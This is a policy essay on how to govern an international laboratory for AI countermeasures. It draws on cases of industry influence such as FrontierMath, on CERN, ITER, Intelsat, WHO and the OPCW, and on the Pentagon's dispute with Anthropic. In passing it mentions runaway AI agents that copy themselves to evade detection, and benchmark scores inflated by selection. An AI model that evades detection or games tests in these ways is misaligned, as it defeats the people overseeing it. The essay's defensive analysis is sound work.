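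Many researchers don't disclose their ties to technology companies. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) checked 295 papers in leading journals for recent funding, employment or collaboration with Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They found ties for 49%, but readers could have learned of a tie from the paper itself in only 20%. Among the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had one of these ties.

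A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the years of company support, and editors were more likely than authors to have ties to companies. Ties were more common than average in papers on how users share misinformation and rare in papers on how platforms work. We would expect this pattern if companies steered research away from their products, but people who study sharing may also need company data more. Past collaboration doesn't show that anyone changed a result.

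A company can influence a field without asking anyone to change a result. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which a company finds scientists whose honest views already suit it and helps them succeed. Drug companies once funded heart researchers whose methods tended to show that certain drugs were safe. Those researchers became prominent, and their methods spread.

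A company can also influence research by controlling access. When Meta worked with academics on a study of the 2020 US election, every experimental design needed the company's approval, which the study's independent observer called "independence by permission". The journals' reviewers did not know at the time that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures, which reduced harmful content during the study. An AI developer could create the same problem by lending a laboratory a model with stronger safeguards than the one its customers use. To prevent this, the access agreement should let the laboratory confirm that the two are identical, and buy ordinary accounts anonymously to compare the models' answers.

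Disclosing financial ties is the easiest remedy, but Abdalla and Abdalla think it only reveals the problem. They favour "sequestration", ending or severely limiting those ties, as public health researchers have done with tobacco companies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues don't want a complete separation, because companies have data that nobody else can provide. A laboratory researching defences against AI depends on companies for access to models in the same way. It could reasonably accept access from developers but refuse their money, and publish the terms of each access agreement. Refusing the money would make it more dependent on governments, so the rules on state funding would matter more.

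### The FrontierMath case

A dispute over an AI test shows how much the wording of a contract matters. OpenAI commissioned Epoch AI to write 300 very difficult mathematics problems, which became the core of a test called FrontierMath. Epoch announced the test in November 2024 without naming its sponsor. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, against a previous best of 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in its paper the same day.

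More than 60 mathematicians helped write the FrontierMath problems, and many didn't know that OpenAI was involved. A LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew wider attention to this. Epoch AI then described its terms with OpenAI in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI owned the problems and had the solutions to all but 50 of them. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to name OpenAI publicly, and written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

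No evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained o3 on the FrontierMath problems, and Epoch's lead mathematician thought the score was genuine. But Epoch couldn't yet confirm it, because it was still preparing the 50 problems it would keep back. OpenAI's promise not to train on the others was only verbal. Commenters on the post pointed out that a company can benefit from a test without training on it, by trying many experimental models on it and keeping the methods that raise the score. OpenAI's competitors couldn't do this with FrontierMath.

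Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied to the post, saying that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of the funding and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. In a later statement, Epoch added that it could have told the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but not which one. Some of the mathematicians had heard this, but Epoch hadn't told all of them.

A defence laboratory could prevent each of these problems with a term in its contracts. It would name its sponsors before work began, put every promise in writing, keep enough test material secret to check a developer's results, and never need a sponsor's permission to publish. A developer could have a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, to repair a dangerous flaw and correct factual errors, after which the laboratory could release its findings. Someone other than the developer should decide whether findings must stay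 secret for security reasons. The laboratory would probably lose some sponsors because of these terms. Epoch had approached several other possible funders before it found OpenAI.

Epoch has since improved its practice and now asks for full editorial independence over anything it will publish. Its list of paid work includes two new jobs for OpenAI in 2026, one of them an audit of FrontierMath's data. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) states that OpenAI funded the test and has exclusive access to part of it.

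But Epoch relies heavily on one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, which gave about $48 million of the $50 million (96%) in large donations that Epoch lists with an amount. Epoch doesn't list amounts for its paid work, so Coefficient's share of its total income may be lower. Nothing indicates that Coefficient has interfered. A laboratory that replaced company money with this kind of support would still need a reserve in case the donor's priorities changed.

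### When the staff become the problem

Rules against outside pressure do not prevent one school of thought from dominating a laboratory. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) cites a broader definition of capture that includes intellectual and ideological dominance. In a defence laboratory, one group of researchers might believe that systems like Bengio's Scientist AI are the only safe basis for defence. They would hire people they considered good researchers, who would tend to agree with them, and within ten years there might be nobody left to test the alternatives.

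Staff also have an interest in keeping their jobs. A laboratory that reported that a threat had passed would weaken its own case for funding. Carrigan and Coglianese note that some scholars think officials often care about more than private gain, which should make bribery and flattery less effective. But people who believe deeply in a mission can be slow to notice evidence against it.

Some protections against outsiders make it easier for insiders to keep control. Petropoulos and colleagues, for example, would let members of the panel that guards the laboratory's mission propose their own successors, subject to the board's approval. This keeps experience in the panel, but it could also keep a group of friends in charge. Outside scientists could nominate half the candidates instead. The laboratory could also reserve perhaps a tenth of its research budget for projects its leaders had rejected,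 and let reviewers from rival schools of thought choose among them. Most of those projects would probably fail, and the directors would resent paying for them.

### Independence against accountability

A rule that stops a minister from pressuring a laboratory's director also stops voters from doing so through the minister. If a laboratory had legal immunity, an endowment, a director who was hard to dismiss and a panel that chose its own successors, it would be very hard to capture and almost impossible to correct. If it also had a powerful defensive AI, it would be the kind of unchecked power that Bengio wanted to prevent.

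Petropoulos and colleagues respond to this objection by proposing to put politicians on the board. They argue that AI is already political, and that a board which only looked neutral would invite hidden political influence. Governments would decide strategy and the director would manage daily work, as at the European Space Agency. They also think public bodies often audit small expenses closely while nobody can explain why a large programme began, so they would focus scrutiny on the large decisions.

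It is hard to separate strategy from daily work. In September 2026 the White House treated British testing of American models as a matter of national policy, although choosing which model to test next looks like a job for scientists. It might be better to divide decisions between ministers and the laboratory according to what a government could gain by interfering. The laboratory should reach its own findings and decide alone whether to warn people, because ministers have an obvious motive to suppress a finding about their own country's companies. Ministers have a more legitimate claim to decide whether the laboratory should build something dangerous, since their citizens would share the risk.

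The protections could also change as the laboratory's work became more dangerous. Petropoulos and colleagues propose deciding in advance which checks to add when the laboratory's AI reaches certain abilities. A laboratory that screened DNA orders and repaired software could safely have long appointments and few supervisors, since its mistakes would usually be limited and reversible. Before training a frontier-level defensive AI, the laboratory should need the consent of most member governments, with no single country able to veto the decision. This would slow the work and give politicians a chance to interfere, but without it a few unelected scientists would decide for everyone.

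## What the record of earlier international organisations shows

Governments have tried many of these rules before. CERN and the fusion project ITER share the cost of research, and Intelsat shared the cost of a satellite network. The World Health Organization (WHO) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) protect the public, which is closer to countermeasure work. In all five, a few members paid much more than the rest, so their histories help to show whether rules can keep the largest contributors from gaining control.

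### Equal votes and unequal payments at CERN

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954 to build particle accelerators that few of them could have afforded alone. Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), each member has one vote in the governing council but pays according to its national income, averaged over three years. CERN lists 25 members for 2026, with Germany paying 20.4% of their contributions, the United Kingdom 15.1%, France 13.0% and Estonia 0.2%.

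Countries that contribute more money have more influence in votes on the budget. A finance committee of all the members makes a recommendation before the council adopts a budget. According to the committee's terms of reference (CERN, 2022), a budget needs the support of two-thirds of the countries voting. The countries in favour must also provide at least 70% of the contributions of the countries present and 51% of all members' contributions.

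If only the number of countries mattered, the 17 smallest payers could recommend a budget while providing just 23% of the money. Because votes are also weighted by contribution, Germany and the United Kingdom, which pay 35.5% of the total, can together block a budget when all 25 members are present. No country can block one alone. According to a draft resolution at CERN, these votes are weighted so that financial decisions are "satisfactorily supported in terms of budgetary contributions".

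A countermeasure network could copy this division, with equal votes on which threats to study and a double majority on the budget. This wouldn't fully separate science from money, since two large contributors could still block a study they disliked by holding up the whole budget, but that would be harder to hide than private pressure on the director.

The convention also bars CERN from work "for military requirements" and obliges it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Members can read what the laboratory produces, so they don't have to take its civilian purpose on trust. Members of a laboratory that kept its defensive methods confidential would not have that reassurance. CERN could also keep these commitments fairly easily, because high-energy particle physics has few direct military uses.

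The seven-year commitment that Petropoulos and colleagues cite ran from 1954, when CERN's convention came into force, so it protected CERN only in its early years. Since late 1961, a member has been able to give notice in one financial year and leave at the end of the next. Yugoslavia left in 1961 and Spain in 1969, though Spain rejoined in 1983. CERN could absorb these losses because neither country was among its largest contributors.

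CERN could withstand its break with Russia for the same reason. In December 2023 its council decided to let the cooperation agreement with Russia expire on 30 November 2024 because of the invasion of Ukraine (CERN, 2023). Russia had been an observer, never a member, and about 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes worked at CERN before the war. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) reports that about 90 of those affected found posts at European or American institutions and could stay.

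CERN and its partners had to replace 2.3 million Swiss francs a year for running experiments, about 0.2% of members' contributions in 2026, as well as equipment worth 50 million francs over several years. A separate agreement with an international institute at Dubna, near Moscow, remained in force, although Russia provides nearly 80% of that institute's budget. Critics see this exception as a loophole, while supporters want to keep one channel open.

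CERN has lasted for more than 70 years and found the Higgs boson in 2012. Its funding formula probably helped, because members didn't have to negotiate every payment from scratch. But they also had little reason to fight over the results, since a discovery like the Higgs boson couldn't be sold or used to threaten another country.

### Building ITER by national share

China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States are building ITER, the world's largest fusion machine, in southern France. According to ITER, Europe's share of the construction cost is 45.6% and each of the other six members' is 9.1%. Members make nine-tenths of their contributions as finished components, systems or buildings rather than money. Each member has an agency with its own staff and budget, which orders the parts from industry.

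ITER's *FAQs* says that members shared out the manufacturing to prepare their own industries to build fusion power plants later, and that this "considerably added to the complexity of the project". *Progress of ITER and Its Importance for Fusion Development* (Barabaschi, 2025) describes how members divided the work on the system that removes heat from the bottom of the machine. Japan makes one set of the heat-resistant targets, Europe makes another set and the supporting bodies, and Russia makes the central domes. A Chinese-led group assembles the 54 units before they go to France.

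ITER's central organisation has to make all these parts fit, but for years it had little control over the national agencies. Outside reviewers warned in 2013 that the project was "in a malaise and could drift out of control", according to Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014). They called the leadership weak and told the council to behave like a board of directors. Politics had also shaped the choice of leader. Japan had received the right to name the first director-general as consolation for losing the competition to host ITER, and the partners then let it name the second.

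In 2008 ITER's managers expected to finish in 2019. By 2016 they planned a first test in 2025 and full fusion experiments, using the hydrogen isotopes deuterium and tritium, in 2035. ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) lists new dates of 2034 for the start of research and 2039 for the full experiments, four years later than the 2016 plan. The 2025 and 2034 dates mark different milestones, because the 2025 date was for a brief, low-energy test of an incomplete machine.

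The cost is harder to establish. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* reports that the latest delay will add €5 billion. TechSpot puts the original price at about $5 billion and the figure before that increase at more than $22 billion. Any total is uncertain, because each member works out what its parts cost in its own currency. In 2014 American officials estimated their 9.1% share at between $3.9 billion and $6.5 billion. If every share cost as much, the whole machine would cost

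$3.9 billion / 0.091 ≈ $43 billion

at the low end and about $71 billion at the high end. Prices in other countries may be lower, so this isn't a good estimate of the total, but it shows how badly payment in kind can hide a project's cost from the people paying for it.

National shares explain only part of the trouble. ITER also blames the pandemic, optimistic planning, poor quality control and the difficulty of building parts nobody had built before. Purely national projects have similar problems. The National Ignition Facility, a laser fusion machine at Lawrence Livermore, opened in 2009, years late and at about three times its original budget.

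ITER has also improved without changing its members' shares. Barabaschi, who has run the project since 2022, reports that it kept to its new schedule and stayed under budget in 2024 and 2025, and did 30% more work in 2024 than in any earlier year. He is judging the project against a plan his own team wrote, but having a realistic plan is an improvement. Stronger central management seems able to offset some of the problems caused by dividing the work among members.

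Russia is still a full member of ITER. Its representatives attended the council meeting in June 2026 (ITER, 2026), nineteen months after CERN ended its cooperation with Russian institutes. Russia supplies a large magnet, the domes and some of the devices that heat the fuel, so the other members would have to find new makers for all of these if they expelled it. Countermeasure laboratories would face the same problem if only one of them knew how to build an essential tool, because that laboratory's government could misbehave a good deal before the others were willing to expel it.

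### How America gave up votes at Intelsat

Intelsat, which ran the first global network of communications satellites, began with the United States in charge. The US wanted a success in the space race and influence in developing countries. It also wanted to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a monopoly that served only rich countries. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill, uses this history to suggest how several countries could build artificial general intelligence together.

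Under the first agreement, signed in 1964, members' votes followed their share of the investment, which depended on how much international telephone traffic they expected to send. This gave the United States 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. On fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed the support of other members with 12.5% of the votes.

If the members couldn't agree within 60 days, the extra support needed for budgets, contracts and launches fell to 8.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that much. European governments could therefore delay these decisions but not block them forever, while the Americans always needed at least one ally. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

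The arrangement produced results quickly. Congress passed the necessary law in August 1962, governments signed the agreement two years later, and the first satellite went up in April 1965. By 1969 the network covered every inhabited continent, in time for the moon landing. But the Americans had a head start, because COMSAT, the private company they had created to manage the system, had ordered the first satellite before the other countries signed.

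To get a favourable agreement quickly, the United States promised to renegotiate it later. The permanent agreements took effect in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40%, however much the country used the system. COMSAT also had to hand over management by 1979. All sides had expected the American technical lead to shrink, so the United States gave up influence that would probably have become harder to keep anyway.

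Regional satellites and then fibre-optic cables took much of Intelsat's business. Competition forced it to cut prices in rich countries, and its rules against price discrimination meant that poorer countries got the lower prices too. After the Cold War, the United States had less reason to support a system that won it friends abroad. Members privatised Intelsat in 2001, after it had achieved most of what they originally wanted.

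Hadshar and MacAskill suggest that an AI project could begin with a few allies, a temporary agreement and weighted votes, with supermajorities for important decisions. They consider Intelsat a useful model if governments build such a project, but don't claim that governments should. A later Forethought proposal, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, also draws heavily on Intelsat but would give the project a monopoly, in law or in practice. As with Hausenloy and colleagues' consortium, no other developer could step in if the project failed.

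If votes in an AI project were proportional to computing power, the United States would have about 75% of them, based on the estimate by Abecassis and colleagues. A 40% cap would cut its share by nearly half. American leaders might accept that in exchange for allied talent, chip-making equipment and legitimacy. But they would have much less reason to commit to a future cap if they expected their lead to grow.

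Intelsat sold a service that earned its members a return on their investment and let their citizens make telephone calls, whereas a good defence against dangerous AI may produce nothing visible for years. Rich members also lost interest in Intelsat once they had alternatives, and a country that had built strong defences of its own might similarly stop paying to protect everybody else.

### Earmarked money at the World Health Organization

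Every member of WHO has one vote in the World Health Assembly, but donors have a great deal of influence over what its staff actually do. Members' compulsory dues cover less than a fifth of the budget. Governments, foundations and other donors give most of the rest voluntarily, and WHO's figures for 2020–21 show that they tied 88% of that money tightly to particular programmes or places. Even if dues had covered a full fifth, the share of the money WHO could spend with much freedom would have been only

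0.20 + 0.80 × 0.12 ≈ 30%.

Earmarking has paid for vaccination campaigns that poor countries could not have afforded, and it lets donors see what their money buys. But few donors want to pay to keep staff on standby for outbreaks. When WHO ran short of money after the financial crisis, it cut its budget for outbreaks and crises from $469 million in 2012–13 to $228 million in 2014–15. Ebola then spread through West Africa, and WHO responded slowly. This was partly because the cuts had left fewer people ready to help, but local health systems were also weak and officials hesitated to raise the alarm.

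Countermeasure research could suffer the same kind of neglect. A donor might be much more willing to pay for a new tool to detect rogue AI than for staff to keep an emergency telephone line open at night.

In 2022 WHO's members agreed to raise their dues gradually to cover half of its core budget by 2030–31. The plan reduced the organisation's dependence on voluntary gifts but could not protect it from a large member leaving. President Trump gave notice of US withdrawal in 2020, President Biden cancelled it in January 2021, and Trump signed a new order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026.

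The United States had been WHO's largest donor and paid 22% of members' dues. In May 2025, eight months before the American withdrawal took effect, members approved a core budget for 2026–27 of $4.2 billion, a fifth less than the $5.3 billion first proposed. WHO planned to cut its workforce by almost a quarter by the middle of 2026. Other donors were cutting aid too, so the American decision was only part of the cause. By WHO's count, the United States left about $260 million in dues unpaid, although it had agreed when it joined in 1948 to pay what it owed before leaving.

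The year's notice gave WHO time to plan its cuts but not to replace the money. The reserve described earlier, enough to cover the largest payer's contribution for two years, would have helped. But WHO could hardly have built one from its earmarked funds, which it had to spend on the projects donors had chosen.

Trump's stated reasons for withdrawing the United States from WHO included its handling of the COVID-19 pandemic and its failure to show independence from the political influence of other members. WHO had praised China's early response while trying to obtain data that Beijing controlled, and it could not send investigators in without permission. An international laboratory that relied on an AI company's goodwill for access might be tempted to flatter the company in the same way.

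### The director whom Washington removed

The OPCW checks that countries obey the treaty banning chemical weapons. In 2000 its members unanimously re-elected its first director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, for a term due to end in 2005. Less than two years later, the United States, which paid 22% of the budget, began campaigning to remove him.

American officials accused Bustani of mismanagement. He said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the treaty, which could have put his inspectors in the country while the United States was making its case for war. The Americans unsuccessfully asked Brazil to withdraw him, then lost a vote in the OPCW's executive council. After warning that the organisation might lose American funding if he stayed, they called a special conference of all members.

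On 22 April 2002, 48 countries voted to dismiss him, seven voted against and 43 abstained. The OPCW then had 145 members, so a third of them were enough to remove its head. They had the required two-thirds majority because abstentions didn't count:

48 / (48 + 7) ≈ 87%.

CERN's convention requires the votes of two-thirds of all member states to dismiss a director-general. Under that rule, the Americans would have needed 97 votes to dismiss Bustani, and they got 48. Countries that wanted neither to offend Washington nor to dismiss him could abstain, but under CERN's rule an abstention would have had the same effect as a vote to keep him. The Americans might have pressed harder if they had needed more votes, but persuading another 49 governments would have been much more difficult.

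In 2003 the International Labour Organization's tribunal, which hears employment disputes at many international bodies, ruled that Bustani's dismissal was unlawful. It awarded him compensation, but by then someone else had his job. An appeal that takes a year does more to protect a director's finances than the director's work. The founders of a countermeasure laboratory could require a tribunal to rule before a dismissal took effect, though they would also need a quick way to suspend a director who was dangerous or corrupt.

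The organisation itself recovered. It received the Nobel Peace Prize in 2013, and in 2023 it confirmed that its members had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared.

### Two laboratories for every sample

The OPCW's testing system is the closest working model for one part of Bengio's network. The organisation has its own laboratory near The Hague, but it relies on more than 20 others around the world to analyse samples from suspected attacks. Most of these belong to governments or universities. They have included Lawrence Livermore, Britain's defence laboratory at Porton Down, and a university institute in Helsinki.

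To join the list and stay on it, a laboratory must do well in regular tests. The OPCW sends out samples, such as soil or water, that contain a few relevant chemicals among many harmless ones. Each laboratory has 15 days to identify them and show its evidence. Reporting a chemical that isn't there counts as a failure, and the OPCW suspends laboratories whose results decline.

After a suspected attack, the process works like this:

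1. Inspectors collect samples, seal them and record everyone who handles them.
2. The OPCW's own laboratory divides each sample and prepares control samples, some clean and some containing known chemicals.
3. The director-general chooses at least two laboratories from the list. They receive coded sets and don't know which samples are the controls.
4. The laboratories analyse their sets separately, and the OPCW compares the results.

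In 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter with a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. British scientists identified the poison, but Russia rejected their conclusion. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) collected its own samples and sent them to four laboratories, which confirmed the British finding.

Russia's foreign minister then announced that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of a different chemical, which Western armies had once possessed. The OPCW replied that the traces came from a control sample its own staff had prepared. It would have struggled much more to answer him without the controls and a record of their contents. The laboratories could identify the poison but not who had used it, and Russia still denied responsibility.

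The system shows that national laboratories, including military ones, can do credible international work if someone else chooses them, tests them and compares their answers. Using existing laboratories would be a cheaper way to create Bengio's network than building new ones. An umbrella organisation could ask laboratories in three countries to examine the same suspicious AI system, along with a harmless system and one with a hidden flaw to check the laboratories' work.

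AI would be harder to test than nerve agents. Chemists can measure a chemical's fixed structure, but an AI's behaviour can change with its instructions, its tools and any signs that it is being tested, so two honest laboratories may disagree. And the OPCW's laboratories identify known kinds of poison after an attack, so their success is weak evidence of whether a network could invent new defences before an attack.

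### How far the comparisons hold

AI moves faster than any of these organisations did when they began. CERN's convention took 15 months to come into force after countries began signing it, and Intelsat's first agreement took two years, which diplomats consider quick. Anthropic launched at least three new models in the ten weeks from 1 September 2026. Governments could save time by starting with a temporary agreement, as Intelsat did, or by choosing existing laboratories, as the OPCW does. If they bargained over who builds which part, as ITER's members did, the models would probably be out of use before the defences against them were ready.

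Companies also hold the main assets in AI, whereas CERN's members owned their accelerators and the US government controlled every rocket that could launch Intelsat's satellites. The OPCW is a better guide because its inspectors visit private chemical plants. Governments signed a treaty and then passed laws that oblige companies to let the inspectors in. A laboratory with only a voluntary agreement has no such legal backing.

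*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* accepts the companies' position and proposes spreading their shares widely among foreign investors, along with government rules and stronger corporate governance. It argues that this would be more practical than a CERN or an Intelsat if AGI arrives soon, which may be true, since the companies already exist. But a Brazilian pension fund that owned shares would receive dividends but no right to study an unreleased model. Foreign investors might also want growth as much as American investors do.

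Another difference is that people can copy software almost for free. ITER's members have to wait for a machine in France, but a software fix written in Montreal could protect a hospital in Nairobi the same day. This removes most of the reason to divide the work by national share. It also gives governments less reason to pay, because they could use the fix without joining. A dangerous model is just as easy to copy, so a theft from one laboratory could do harm everywhere.

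People also tend to remember the organisations that survived. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control the most dangerous nuclear activities, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan and it never took effect. In the 1960s, a European organisation called ELDO built a rocket with a British first stage, a French second stage and a German third stage. The rocket never put a satellite into orbit, and ELDO's members cancelled it in 1973. France then led the work on its successor, Ariane, which reached orbit on its first flight in 1979.

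The case against national shares is stronger with ELDO than with ITER alone, because many of the same countries succeeded after they put one country in charge. A list of famous institutions makes international cooperation look easier than it is. Four of the five organisations here still operate under their founding treaties, and a fair sample would include more failures like ELDO. The ratings in the table allow for this bias and for the differences between AI and the earlier technologies.

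| Finding | Main evidence | Strength of the evidence for AI defence |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes can work with very unequal payments if large payers have extra say over the budget | CERN, for decades | Moderate; CERN's members had little commercial or military advantage to fight over |
| Dividing one product among countries adds delay and cost | ITER and ELDO | Fairly strong that it adds some; weak on how much |
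| A leading country may accept fewer votes later in return for a quick start | Intelsat | Weak; one case, in which everyone expected the leader's advantage to shrink |
| Earmarked money leads to neglect of general preparedness | WHO before the Ebola epidemic | Moderate; other failures also slowed the response |
| Losing the largest payer forces deep cuts, even with a year's notice | WHO in 2025 and 2026 | Fairly strong, although other donors cut their aid too |
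| A powerful member can remove a director if abstentions don't count | OPCW in 2002 | Strong that it can happen; one case says little about how often |
| National laboratories can produce trusted results under international control | OPCW's laboratory network | Strong for identifying chemicals; moderate for testing AI |
| An international body can develop new defences as fast as AI improves | None of the five attempted anything similar | No direct evidence either way |

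## Secrecy, military use and the question of who may join

CERN can publish its results and refuse military work partly because its results have little military use. Armies and criminals would both want the results of research on defences against dangerous AI, so the founders of a laboratory have to decide what to keep secret, whom to serve and which countries to trust. A laboratory can admit anyone if it publishes everything, but if it holds dangerous secrets it has to choose its members carefully, and outsiders will find it harder to believe that its work is purely defensive.

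### What to publish and what to keep secret

In his Senate testimony, Bengio asked for "shared as well as classified" countermeasures and said that research on AI safety should be open to everyone. Two months later, his essay put more weight on confidentiality. He is clearly right that some defences need it. For example, if a program detects runaway AI agents because they copy themselves at night, an attacker who reads its code can evade detection by making the agents copy themselves during the day.

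But secrecy can hide mistakes. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knew everything about it except the key. Cryptographers now publish their methods so that others can look for errors. A defence that only a dozen people have examined may have a weakness that none of them noticed, and a capable AI might find it by trial and error without reading about the defence.

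How secret a result should be depends on what an attacker could do with it. Some defences work just as well when everybody knows about them, so a laboratory can publish them. A procedure for shutting down a data centre in an emergency is one example, as long as the published version leaves out passwords and telephone numbers.

Other results, such as the signs that reveal a network of AI-run social media accounts, are harmless in themselves but stop working once attackers learn of them. All members need these results to protect their own citizens, so the laboratory should share them with every member but nobody else.

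A few results would directly help someone cause harm, such as an unrepaired flaw in the software that runs power stations or a reliable way around a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons. Most member governments don't need the details. The laboratory could tell only the people who can fix the problem and a reviewer from another country who checks that they do.

Results can also become less sensitive. Once most owners have repaired a software flaw, for example, publishing it does little harm and helps programmers avoid similar mistakes. Each secret could therefore have an expiry date, perhaps 90 days for a flaw and two years for a detection method, and a panel would have to approve any extension. Without a deadline, officials will tend to keep too much secret, because they risk blame for a leak but rarely for excessive caution.

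Outsiders could still check some of the secret work. The laboratory could publish how many results it held at each level, and let reviewers from several countries test its defences against attacks its staff had never seen. The reviewers could then report how often a defence worked without revealing how it worked. This would be weaker evidence than open publication, since the public would have to trust the reviewers.

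### The costs and benefits of another member

A new member brings more computers to protect and more scientists, but also more people who could leak a secret. Suppose a detection tool protects only members' computers, each member has a 2% chance of leaking the tool's design within a year, and one leak makes the tool useless everywhere. If leaks are independent, the chance that the design stays secret for the year with n members is 0.98ⁿ. In the table, the countries with the most computers are assumed to join first.

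| Members | Share of the world's computers | Chance the secret lasts a year | Expected share still protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 90% | 36% |
| 10 | 55% | 82% | 45% |
| 20 | 65% | 67% | 43% |
| 40 | 75% | 45% | 33% |

On these invented figures, the network should stop growing at around ten members. More generally, if the existing members have a share C of the computers and a new one has a chance p of leaking, it improves the expected protection only if its own share is greater than

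C × p / (1 − p).

With C at 55% and p at 2%, the newcomer needs about 1.1% of the world's computers to be worth admitting. If it were ten times as likely to leak, it would need about 14%. China might have that many, so even a member that others distrust could be worth admitting to this part of the work. The formula leaves out the worse possibility that a member uses the secret for its own attacks.

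Small countries would rarely qualify under this calculation. The network could still protect them by giving them a finished program without its design, but they would have to trust foreign software, and attackers who obtained a copy could practise against it. Leaks don't matter for results that are safe to publish, and every extra country helps. It therefore makes sense to have a small membership for the most dangerous secrets and a much larger one for everything else.

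### Why a ban on military use is hard to write

The US National Security Agency found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and kept it secret for years to break into foreign computers. The agency's attack tool was stolen, and published in April 2017. A month later criminals or spies used it in WannaCry, a worm that locked computers in about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals across England. Microsoft had issued a repair in March, but many owners hadn't installed it. If the agency had told Microsoft as soon as it found the flaw, the same discovery would have helped protect Windows computers.

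A ban on military work therefore can't simply list forbidden tools. It could instead restrict what the research is for, who pays for it or who receives the results.

| Ban on | What it would stop | What could get past it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purposes | A project to disable another country's power grid | A flaw-finding tool that its makers call defensive | Auditors have to judge intentions |
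| Funders | A defence ministry choosing projects through its grants | An army that uses published results, or a science ministry that pays on its behalf | Less money for civilian protection |
| Recipients | A laboratory handing an unrepaired flaw to an army | A civilian agency that passes it on | Some agencies that would deploy the defences can't have them |

Accountants can fairly easily check compliance with a ban on certain funders, but such a ban doesn't control what anyone does with the results. A ban on certain recipients controls this more directly, but it conflicts with Bengio's plan for national-security agencies to help deploy the defences. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which helps hospitals and companies protect their computers, is part of GCHQ, an intelligence agency that also breaks into foreign networks. A laboratory that refused to deal with GCHQ would lose its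 main route to British hospitals.

A rule about conduct would probably work better. The laboratory could promise to report every flaw to the software's maker within a few days, and never to give working attack code to a member government. Auditors could compare the date of each discovery with the date of the report, and could plant a flaw in test software to see whether the laboratory reported it. Armies could still benefit from the work under this rule, because a repair that protects a hospital may also protect a missile base.

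### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic tried to ban some uses of its Claude models when it supplied them to the US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms for military users in January 2026 allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which broadly means letting machines decide whom to kill.

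These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. A countermeasure laboratory that handed its tools to a security agency would have the same problem.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that the lawmakers who wrote existing law had not anticipated what AI could do for surveillance. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every AI contract.

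Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose the government to spying or sabotage. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth also barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even on non-military work. He signed a formal designation on 3 March.

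The government relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

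On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled largely for Anthropic. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The official justification was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was meant to support. The government had also backed away from its main technical claim, that Anthropic could access Claude after the military had installed it. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

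The government's remaining claim was that it couldn't trust a company that had criticised it in the press. Lin doubted that officials feared sabotage, since they had kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a risk. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September the Washington appeals court voted two to one to uphold the parallel designation. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. The majority also rejected the free speech and due process claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, saying the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

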